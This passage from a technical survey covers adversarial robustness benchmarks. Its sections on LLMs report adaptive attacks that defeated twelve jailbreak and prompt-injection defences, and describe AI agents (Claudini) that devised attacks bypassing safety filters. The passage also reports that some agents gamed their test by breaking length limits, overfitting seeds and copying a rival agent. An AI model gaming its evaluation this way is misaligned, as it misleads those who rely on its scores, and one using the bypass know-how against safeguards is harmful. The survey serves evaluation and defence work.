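AutoAttack warns that it may have overestimated robust accuracy whenever Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers the figure more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. The warning originated with tests of k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with noisy gradients, whose inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, but Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the reduction. A black-box attack should not do so much better than attacks with full access to the model, so Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell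 to 7.4%.

Outsiders can submit their own adaptive attacks to RobustBench, and the leaderboard shows the lowest result from any attack as the "best known" robust accuracy. According to the RobustBench website, standard and adaptive tests are complementary, but adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition".

### Current results

In early April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks was still the 2024 entry, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The original PGD adversarial training from 2018 has 44.04%, the best 2021 entry has 66.56%, and the best 2023 entry has 71.07%. RobustBench's best CIFAR-100 model has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%. Scores for common corruptions are much higher because nobody picks the worst corruption for each image. In August 2025, two models shared first place on RobustBench's common-corruptions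 leaderboard with 92.78%.

One CIFAR-10 entry allows a check on AutoAttack because its network was trained to have a provable minimum robust accuracy, which is 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, which is at most 0.4 points above the true figure. But this network is small and designed to be easy to analyse, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

Only four of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries have a best known score more than one point below AutoAttack's. This is weak evidence that AutoAttack's scores are usually right, since many of the models may never have been tested with a serious adaptive attack. Three of the four entries, and one on CIFAR-100, add a new component to a model already on the leaderboard. These components include MeanSparse, which simplifies the network's internal signals, and a neural ODE block, which is meant to keep small changes from growing.

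| Added component | Dataset | Original model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the component seems to add between one and five points under AutoAttack, but the model scores below the original after a stronger attack. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead both leaderboards. The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with an approximate gradient for the added step. For the neural ODE block, adding adversarial examples made on the original model was enough. These results remove the evidence that the components help, but they do not prove that the components do harm, because the original models'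 scores are also only upper limits on robustness.

The leaderboard has a warning for the neural ODE model but none for the MeanSparse models. The warning appears only if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so it can't replace an adaptive attack.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without eliminating the adversarial examples. For example, the gradient may be zero, or the loss may vary so sharply between neighbouring images that the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the loss nearby.

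Masking can occur unintentionally. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, trains a model to give similar outputs on an original image and an altered copy. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. The table compares a normal run with one they call unstable.

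| Accuracy under | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| APGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who relied on ordinary accuracy and a short PGD test would choose the unstable model, which is only about half as robust as the other. AutoAttack combines attacks because each one breaks some images that the others miss. In the normal run, the full suite therefore leaves 20.3% of the images correctly classified, one percentage point less than the best single attack does.

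Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if accuracy was at least eight points lower under Square Attack than under PGD. With their default settings, seven of ten runs were unstable. Doubling the weight that TRADES gives to robustness left no unstable runs, while cutting it to a third of the default made all ten unstable. A robustness score therefore describes a particular trained model rather than the training method, so ranking methods requires training several models with each.

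The cause seems to be how TRADES trains the model. An attack tries to increase the difference between the model's outputs on the original and attacked images, and training reduces it. The model can reduce this difference either by becoming robust or by making the attack fail without becoming robust. In some rounds of training, the unstable model classified the attacked images more accurately than the originals, which suggests that it had adapted to that particular attack.

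Li and colleagues also measured masking directly, with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC = max ⟨x + δ − x′, ∇L(x′)⟩ over all permitted δ

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image at which the attack stopped, and ∇L(x′) is the gradient of the loss at x′. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers value by value and adding the results. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best permitted image. Suppose an image has one pixel, the budget is 8 brightness steps and the attack stopped at 5. If each further step would raise the loss by 0.2, FOSC is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the attack had stopped at 8, FOSC would be zero because the whole budget would have been used.

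In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed. Some runs later recovered on their own, which gave Li and colleagues the idea of adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. But a low FOSC does not rule out gradient masking, because FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero everywhere and gives the attack no information. Testers therefore need to combine FOSC with a check for zero gradients and a black-box attack.

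### Diffusion purification and repeated tries

Diffusion purification breaks RobustBench's rule against randomness because it adds random noise to each incoming image. It then uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to clean the image before passing it to the classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model is meant to restore something close to a natural image.

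According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack failed against diffusion-based purification because the gradients vanished or exploded, computing them took too much memory, and the results were too random. *DiffAttack* proposed an attack designed for these problems, and *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed another. *DiffHammer* also pointed out that testing each image once underestimates the risk, since an attacker can resubmit the same image and get a new random draw.

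If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An image that fools the model 10% of the time has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once in ten tries. The number of tries to allow depends on how the model is used. A login system might block someone after ten failures, but a spam filter usually cannot stop a sender from trying again.

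Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that the earlier tests, including the special attacks, also used faulty gradients. Some code ran the diffusion model at slightly different time steps when it computed the gradient, because of a rounding difference in a software library. Other code left out part of the gradient or averaged over too few random draws. Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and used up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10.

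With the corrections, plain AutoAttack did much better than earlier tests had suggested, even with only one try per image. Adding repeated tries brought robust accuracy below 17.19%. The special features of the earlier attacks made them weaker, so designing an attack for a particular defence doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

Kassis and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. This helped against ordinary attacks, but a new attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels reduced robust accuracy to about zero. That is a problem for anyone relying on purification. But because the new attack limits how visible a change is instead of using an ℓp budget, its success doesn't disprove a claim about small ℓ∞ changes. The earlier AutoAttack result is better evidence against such claims.

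Developers have continued to propose new forms of purification. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard forms have a robust accuracy of 0.0% under Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack, and reports that a new form resists the attack much better. However, this test used only 64 images and 20 random draws per step because of the computing it required. Slow defences can also escape a full test. In audio, *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an adaptive test that left out one of the competing defences because attacking it required too much computing.

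### Twelve defences for language models

Tests of language models have relied even more heavily on fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted it, without tightly limiting computing power. The table gives the success rates they measured.

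| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
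| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. These figures were accurate, but they measured resistance only to a particular set of old prompts.

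Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find, so an automated test alone is not enough to support a claim of security. The comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, so it does not show that a typical person does better than the search. Against image classifiers, however, simple gradient attacks have long done better than people.

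The results are not a ranking of the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the tasks differ, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is a better filter, or only that its attacker was less lucky. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### When an adaptive attack fails

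A failed adaptive attack is harder to interpret. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a defence that uses a program outside the model to check each action the agent tries to take against a list of permitted actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. They argue that such defences may be harder to defeat because the attacker has to get past a fixed rule as well as mislead a model. However, a language model helps update Progent's list, and the adaptive attack targeted that part of the defence.

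The table shows attack success rates from AgentDojo, averaged over three runs with a small agent.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, acknowledge this and think that the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. Using the better attack for each application would give an average success rate of 4.8%, so the adaptive result alone makes Progent look more secure than it is. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, so part of the security may come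 from the agent doing less.

Their protocol for future tests is more useful than this single result. The attacker knows the defence and its rules, and tries several routes:

- text optimised against the defence
- false information about where a piece of text came from
- attempts to persuade the user to approve an action
- leaks through indirect signals

The tester reports the attack success rate, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much extra computation the defence needs. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, so their study covers a small part of the protocol.

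### Using AI agents as attackers

Adaptive testing would be much easier to require if software could do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break published defences for image classifiers. In the version presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in real research code.

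An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark of 51 real implementations of defences and 24 exercises. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack. The researchers warn that the results are not a final verdict on any defence, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

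Much of the difficulty was in getting code to run, which has little to do with security. The best agent in that version got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form and obtained usable gradients from 22, but broke only 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow framework, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. People have similar trouble running research code. The researchers started with 211 papers that had public code and, after a few hours' work on each, could run the defences from only 46. A benchmark could remove much of this difficulty by requiring developers to submit working code in a standard format.

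Newer models also did much better on real code. In the ICML version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences. The later Claude Opus 4 broke a similar share of the exercises, 79%, but 30% of the real defences. Stronger models have come out since, so the 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents develop new attack algorithms for language models instead of attacking one defence at a time. Each agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results. It repeatedly writes a new version, tests it within a fixed computing limit and uses the result to plan the next one. On 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen, their best algorithm got past a safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published one. Against a larger version of MetaSecAlign, an algorithm that the agents developed on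 unrelated models succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. When one agent started with a single published algorithm instead of the full collection, its best result was far worse, even though it could search the internet. A good attack library therefore also improves the adaptive tests agents can run.

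The agents sometimes cheated as well. After running out of real improvements, one made its attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. This raised its score in development but not on the unseen cases. Another copied ideas from a competing agent on the same computers. A platform that uses agents as attackers therefore has to enforce the limits itself and keep the final test cases hidden.

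*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least be tested against an attack by such agents. That seems reasonable for defences with open weights. But the algorithms need full access to the model, so they can't directly test a commercial system that returns only text. Human attackers are also still needed, given how much the automated search missed in the competition.

### Requiring an adaptive round

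One compromise is to run a standard suite on every entry and then require an adaptive attack before giving the entry a final rank. The suite would provide a common baseline and quickly eliminate weak defences. The adaptive attack would catch defences such as MeanSparse, whose AutoAttack scores were good enough for first place. RobustBench already shows both kinds of result, but it invites adaptive attacks without requiring them.

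Someone other than the defence's inventors should carry out the adaptive round. Inventors know the defence best, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to try to break it, but inventors have little incentive to succeed. Croce and colleagues cite a study of defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, in which other researchers still broke many of the defences with new adaptive attacks.

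The main objection is that the ranking would then partly measure the attackers' effort. An obscure defence may keep a high score because only one student spent an afternoon attacking it, while a famous one may face dozens of skilled teams. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A model tested with one attempt per task could therefore rank above a safer one tested with a hundred.

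A fixed suite also has this problem, because the same attacks don't test every defence equally well. AutoAttack's score was nearly exact for the network with the proof but about 11 points too high for k-Winners-Take-All. The organisers can make the adaptive round fairer by setting a minimum effort for every entry, such as a number of expert hours, queries and computing hours, and by publishing how much each entry received. They can also treat small differences in score as ties, since another week of attacks might reverse them.

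AI agents could make the effort spent attacking each defence more uniform, because the same agent can attack every entry with the same budget. In the first AutoAdvExBench tests, this cost less than four dollars per defence. But developers could then tune their defences to defeat that agent, as they can with AutoAttack. The organisers would have to replace the agent regularly, retest old entries, and keep the leaderboard open to anyone with a better attack.

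## Turning many attack results into a score

A standard suite followed by an adaptive round produces dozens or hundreds of results for each model, one for every combination of attack, norm and budget. To rank models in a single order, organisers have to decide which results to combine and how, and that decision alone can determine which of two models comes first.

### Mean, minimum and union accuracy

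Suppose testers run three attacks, each at one budget, on two models. The last row gives the highest accuracy that any known model has kept under each attack.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 10% | 46.7% | 10% |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 40% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Best known | 70% | 60% | 50% | | |

Someone who tests only with attack 1 or ranks by the mean will choose model A, though it leads by only 3.3 points on the mean. Someone who ranks by the minimum will choose model B, which leads by 30 points.

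Each summary corresponds to a different attacker. The mean is the expected accuracy against someone who picks one of the three attacks at random. Carlini objected to DEEPSEC's averages for this reason. The minimum is the accuracy against an attacker who knows which attack works best overall and uses it on every input. A more capable attacker tries all three on each input and keeps whichever works. Accuracy against that attacker is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack, called union accuracy.

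The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate union accuracy. Model A's cannot exceed 10% and model B's cannot exceed 40%, but either could be zero, because the images on which a model withstands one attack may be those on which it fails against another. In practice, a model usually withstands different attacks on many of the same images. In Li and colleagues' normal and unstable TRADES runs, for example, union accuracy under AutoAttack was less than two points below the minimum accuracy under any single attack. A benchmark can report union accuracy only if it stores the result for every input.

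Adding an attack to a suite can lower the minimum accuracy and the union accuracy but never raise them, so scores from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. The mean accuracy is easier to manipulate, since adding a weak attack raises it.

Even union accuracy is an average over inputs, so it can hide the ones that are easiest to attack. Jung and Szyller propose an audit that rates a failure as more severe when a smaller change causes it. A benchmark could similarly report how small a change can fool the model on the 1% of images where it is most vulnerable.

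### Curves over every budget

Accuracy at one ε is one point on a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. Dong and colleagues recommended publishing the whole curve because two models' curves can cross, which reverses their ranking. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues measured how much rankings depend on ε by testing 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. When they moved ε away from the values RobustBench uses, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all 10 ImageNet models shifted by at least two under ℓ∞.

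Some of this reordering is unsurprising, because robust accuracy at very small budgets ranks models in nearly the same order as ordinary accuracy. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose curves crossed above the usual budget, so most of the changes under that norm probably happen below it. The CIFAR-10 group also mixes models trained to withstand attacks under different norms, so for models trained against the same norm, a single well-chosen ε may be less misleading than the figures suggest.

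To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each curve with the area under a "defense frontier". For each image, the frontier takes the model that withstands the largest change. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is:

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier

As in AttackBench, each area is the average of the smallest changes that fool the model. Suppose two models classify four images correctly, and the attacks need these changes, in brightness steps, to fool them.

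| Image | Model C | Model D | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Both models have a DOI of 5/6, or 83%. But at a budget of 3 steps, model C keeps 75% accuracy and model D keeps 50%, while at 8 steps model C drops to 0% and model D stays at 50%. The index therefore does not show how each model's accuracy changes with the budget, which a curve would show.

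The DOI depends on which models are compared, just as AttackBench's scores depend on which attacks it includes. If a new model withstood changes of up to 12 steps on the first image, the frontier's average would rise to 8.5, and the DOI of models C and D would fall to 59% although neither had changed. The index also still involves a choice of budgets, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, including any that are large enough to change what the picture shows. Scionis and colleagues calculate the DOI separately for each norm, so a model still has four scores.

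### How MultiRobustBench adjusts for difficulty

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tried to combine attacks that don't share a norm or even a type of change. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. That makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The nine types are:

- changes limited under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms
- shifts in colour
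- small movements of individual pixels, and a smoother "elastic" distortion
- two kinds of change to the image's compressed JPEG form
- changes limited by LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by a neural network's internal signals and matches human perception better than an ℓp norm

Some of these attacks are much harder to withstand than others. If even the best possible model could only guess under one of them, union accuracy would be below the level of guessing for every model, however well it resisted the rest. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy that any model can achieve under that attack. They call the result the competitiveness ratio (CR) and summarise it in two ways:

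CR (average) = 100 × mean of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) over all attacks P

CR (worst case) = 100 × minimum of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) over all attacks P

Here acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc\*(P) is the best achievable accuracy under P. The ratios for models A and B are as follows.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 73.3 | 20 |
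| Model B | 64.3 | 75 | 80 | 73.1 | 64.3 |

The two models have almost the same average score, but model B's worst-case score is more than three times as high as the other model's. The adjustment also changes which attack counts as model B's worst. Its accuracy is lowest under attack 3, but no known model does much better there, so its worst result after the adjustment is under attack 1.

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimated it by training a small network, ResNet-18, directly on each attack and averaging three runs. A larger model can beat this estimate and get a ratio above 100 on one attack, which offsets a failure on another when the ratios are averaged. The comparison is also demanding, because it compares one general-purpose model with a different specialist for each attack, and none of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks in the test. Perhaps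 no single model can match all the specialists, which would make a ratio of 100 on every attack impossible.

The best average ratio was 67.76, from a model trained on three norms with additional data. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since the best achievable accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model with that ratio classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Dai and colleagues conclude that defences had made progress on average, but that all 16 did worse than guessing in the worst case.

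That comparison also shows that an inaccurate model can get a high worst-case score. A program that called every image a cat would have 10% accuracy under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, three times that of the best real model. MultiRobustBench would exclude this program because it has no usable gradient, but the problem also affects real networks. Dai and colleagues found that the worst-case ratio often falls as a network trains, because an untrained network is only guessing and attacks have little accuracy to remove. The three models with the best worst-case ratios also had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 16. Worst-case scoring therefore also needs a minimum ordinary accuracy.

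One attack type can also determine the whole result. When Dai and colleagues trained one kind of defence for longer, its overall worst-case ratio fell entirely because of elastic attacks, while the worst-case ratio for every other type rose. The worst-case scores also depend on the range of strengths tested, since a minimum over 20 strengths will often come from the strongest. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the scores might have been much better if the organisers had stopped at a lower strength.

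### The stability constant

Developers train a defence against attacks of a particular strength, and real attackers may go slightly beyond it. Dai and colleagues want accuracy to fall gradually in that case, so they also calculate a stability constant (SC):

SC = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

The constant is the largest ratio of the change in a model's accuracy to the change in difficulty between two attacks, P₁ and P₂, and a lower value is better. P₁ is an attack the defence trained on, or no attack, and P₂ is any attack in the benchmark. The difficulty of an attack, s(P), is the error rate of the ResNet-18 trained on it. The maximum covers only pairs whose difficulties differ by three percentage points or less. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under an attack with a difficulty of 40% and 54% under one with a difficulty of 42%. Its accuracy changes by six points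 while the difficulty changes by two, so the constant is at least 3.

The published constants are far larger than this, ranging from about 458 to 5,823 for models trained on attacks. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 is possible only if two attacks differ in difficulty by less than 0.02 points. A difference that small between averages of three training runs is almost certainly chance, so the constant mostly reflects which attacks happened to be nearly tied. Requiring a minimum difference in difficulty, such as one point, would make the constant more meaningful.

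Very low values can also mislead. One model had a constant of 1.75, but there were few pairs to compare because the model had not been trained on any attack. Its constant fell to zero when Dai and colleagues narrowed the limit from three points to one.

### Results since 2023

Later work has continued to raise the average ratio. *MultiRobustBench* describes an experiment in which a ResNet-18 reached an average ratio of 69.14 with extra synthetic training images, while its worst-case ratio hardly changed. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports a further improvement for ResNet-18 from choosing the training attacks adaptively. Its comparison covers ordinary accuracy, the average ratio and computing cost, none of which can show whether the new models do better than guessing under their worst attack.

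Talluri used the Auto-ART platform to test ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard under other kinds of change. Across all the kinds, the models' average accuracy was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but in the detailed results that gap is 11.2 points.

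The models were consistently least robust to ℓ1 attacks. This isn't surprising for models trained against ℓ∞ changes, but the size of the drop depends on the budgets. There is no natural way to match an ℓ1 budget of 10 to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and a larger ℓ1 budget would widen the gap. Talluri also used only one ℓ1 attack, EAD, which fell well short of the best results in AttackBench, so the true worst-case robustness may be even lower.

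Talluri redefines both MultiRobustBench measures in Auto-ART. The competitiveness ratio becomes a model's mean accuracy across norms divided by its best accuracy under any one norm. Model A would have a ratio of 67% and model B 96%, but a model with 10% accuracy under every norm would have a ratio of 100%. The stability constant becomes the standard deviation of the accuracies, which has the same fault, since a uniformly bad model is perfectly stable. Readers can't compare figures from the two platforms, even though the measures have the same names.

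Averages can also be misleading outside image classification. Zhang and colleagues trained malware detectors on six attacks at once. A version that prioritized the strongest attack stopped only 0.6% of the examples from the boundary attack, one of the six. Another version that averaged over the attacks stopped only about 30% of the examples from three of the other five. The researchers report that a third weighting gave stable results against all six.

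Other research allows the defender to change the model. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) assumes that defenders don't know every attack in advance but can adjust when they learn of a new one. A benchmark of such defences would have to repeat the old attacks after each update, because an update that makes a defence more robust to one attack can make it less robust to another.

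### Item response theory in Canary

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CANARY*, combine results in a different way. Their platform calculates 26 metrics and turns them into a score with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to grade exams. As *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) explains, the theory relates a test taker's hidden ability and a question's difficulty to the answers the tester observes. In a robustness benchmark, the model under test takes the exam and the attacks are the questions. A common version of the theory uses this formula:

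probability of withstanding the attack = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the attack's difficulty, and a is the attack's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model one unit above the attack's difficulty withstands it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 27% of the time. If a is 2, the figures are 88% and 12%. Software estimates all three together from the table of results.

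Adjusting for an attack's difficulty is most useful when models have faced different attacks, because it avoids penalising a model that faced only hard ones. If every model has faced the same attacks and those attacks have equal discrimination, models are ranked by the number of attacks they withstood, regardless of difficulty. Differences in discrimination give attacks unequal weights. An attack has high discrimination if the models that withstand it also do well against the others.

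Suppose a new adaptive attack breaks the apparent leader but leaves weaker models unharmed. Its results disagree with those of the other attacks, so it receives a low discrimination value and counts for little, even though its success against the leader may be the most important result in the security test. Discounting that kind of disagreement makes sense in an exam, where a question that only the best students get wrong is probably faulty.

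Sun and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method. The first is that all the tests measure a single trait. Their own results, from 15 widely used image classifiers, give some reason to doubt this. The table shows how often the attacks fooled four of the models, along with the scores, which run from 0 for the weakest model to 1 for the strongest.

| Model | Fooled, white-box | Score, white-box | Fooled, black-box | Score, black-box |
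|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 82.1% | 1.00 | 32.9% | 0.93 |
| Vision Transformer | 86.8% | 0.76 | 50.7% | 0.36 |
| ConvNeXt | 91.6% | 0.31 | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| DenseNet | 96.1% | 0.67 | 53.2% | 0.66 |

Vision Transformer ranks far above ConvNeXt under white-box attacks but far below it under black-box attacks. Across all 15 models the two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, so a single trait explains much of the difference in robustness between models. But a buyer choosing between Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt would need to know which kind of attack to expect and how each model performs under it, and a combined score would hide the separate results.

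The method also assumes that results on different attacks are independent once ability is taken into account, but many attacks are closely related. In Canary's tests, two iterative gradient attacks, I-FGSM and PGD, fooled the models 96.9% and 96.4% of the time and were almost identical on most other metrics. The method treats them as two separate pieces of evidence, so a library with ten variants of one attack will count that attack roughly ten times.

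The remaining assumption, that a more able model does better on every attack, fails when a defence masks gradients. Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES model did better than the normal one under a short PGD attack but only half as well under Square Attack, and no single value of θ can account for both results.

The scores are also easy to misread. EfficientNetV2's score of 1.00 means only that it was the best of the 15 models, but white-box attacks still fooled it 82% of the time. DenseNet scores more than twice as high as ConvNeXt under white-box attacks, even though the attacks fooled DenseNet more often, presumably because the score includes other metrics, such as changes in the model's confidence.

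Item response theory seems more useful for choosing attacks than for scoring models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, explains that the difficulty of a test's items determines which models it can tell apart, and that harder items separate highly robust models. In Canary's tests, the DeepFool attack fooled the models 99.9% of the time, so it could hardly distinguish between them. An organiser could replace such an attack with one of medium difficulty, as long as the full suite keeps the strongest attacks to measure the worst case.

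### Evasion, backdoors and privacy in one number

All these methods combine results of one kind, namely accuracy on altered images. A cross-domain platform would also have results for backdoors, privacy and other risks, and some developers want a total. Auto-ART's Security Score, for example, is:

S = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified robustness

Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which the tester can guarantee that no change within the budget will succeed. Under this formula, a classifier that is always right on unaltered inputs and always wrong on attacked ones scores 0.4, the same as a classifier with 60% accuracy that resists 40% of attacks and has no certified robustness. Most people who defend systems would not consider these two equally secure.

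Combining results into a score is harder when they measure different harms. Suppose a hospital compares two models trained on patient records. In the table, a higher number is better for every result. The privacy result is the share of patients in the training data whom an attacker fails to identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Correct under evasion | Backdoor trigger fails | Patients not identified | Mean |
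|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 60% | 95% | 92% | 82.3% |
| Model F | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 81.5% |

Model E has the higher mean, but an attacker can identify 8% of its patients, 16 times the 0.5% for model F. In percentage points, this difference of 7.5 is smaller than the ten-point difference in evasion. As multiples of chance, the identification rates are 80 for model E and five for model F. Both scales are reasonable, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

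The percentages don't have the same baseline either. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on a ten-class task. In this example, guessing also identifies 0.1% of patients, so perfect privacy is 99.9%. The success rate of a backdoor trigger can also have a baseline above zero.

Any total therefore needs weights, and choosing them means judging which harm matters most. With equal weights, model E wins. If privacy gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, model F wins by 86.0% to 84.8%. Model E ranks higher only if evasion's weight is more than three-quarters of privacy's. A hospital and the maker of a photo-sorting app would probably choose different weights, and neither would be wrong.

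Money could serve as a common unit. An organisation could estimate the likelihood of each attack and the damage it would cause, multiply the two and add up the expected losses. This is sensible for a particular system whose owner knows what is at stake. The people who run a public benchmark don't know who will use the model or what for, so they have no basis for the estimates.

There is still a reasonable case for publishing one number, because buyers and managers want a simple answer, and if a benchmark's organisers don't calculate a total, somebody else will, possibly with worse weights. But organisers can meet some of this demand without fixing the weights for everyone. MultiRobustBench's website lets visitors choose which attack types count towards the metrics, although the official ranking stays the same. Organisers could also mark the comparisons that don't depend on the weights. If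 one model does at least as well as another on every result and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights.

### Profiles, pass marks and the attacker's cost

A profile lists the results for each attack type separately. This keeps the most information, but readers have to make their own comparisons, and few will read 180 numbers per model. Grouping the results makes a profile easier to read. For example, it could give the union accuracy for each type of evasion, a curve for each norm, and separate figures for backdoors, privacy and delay.

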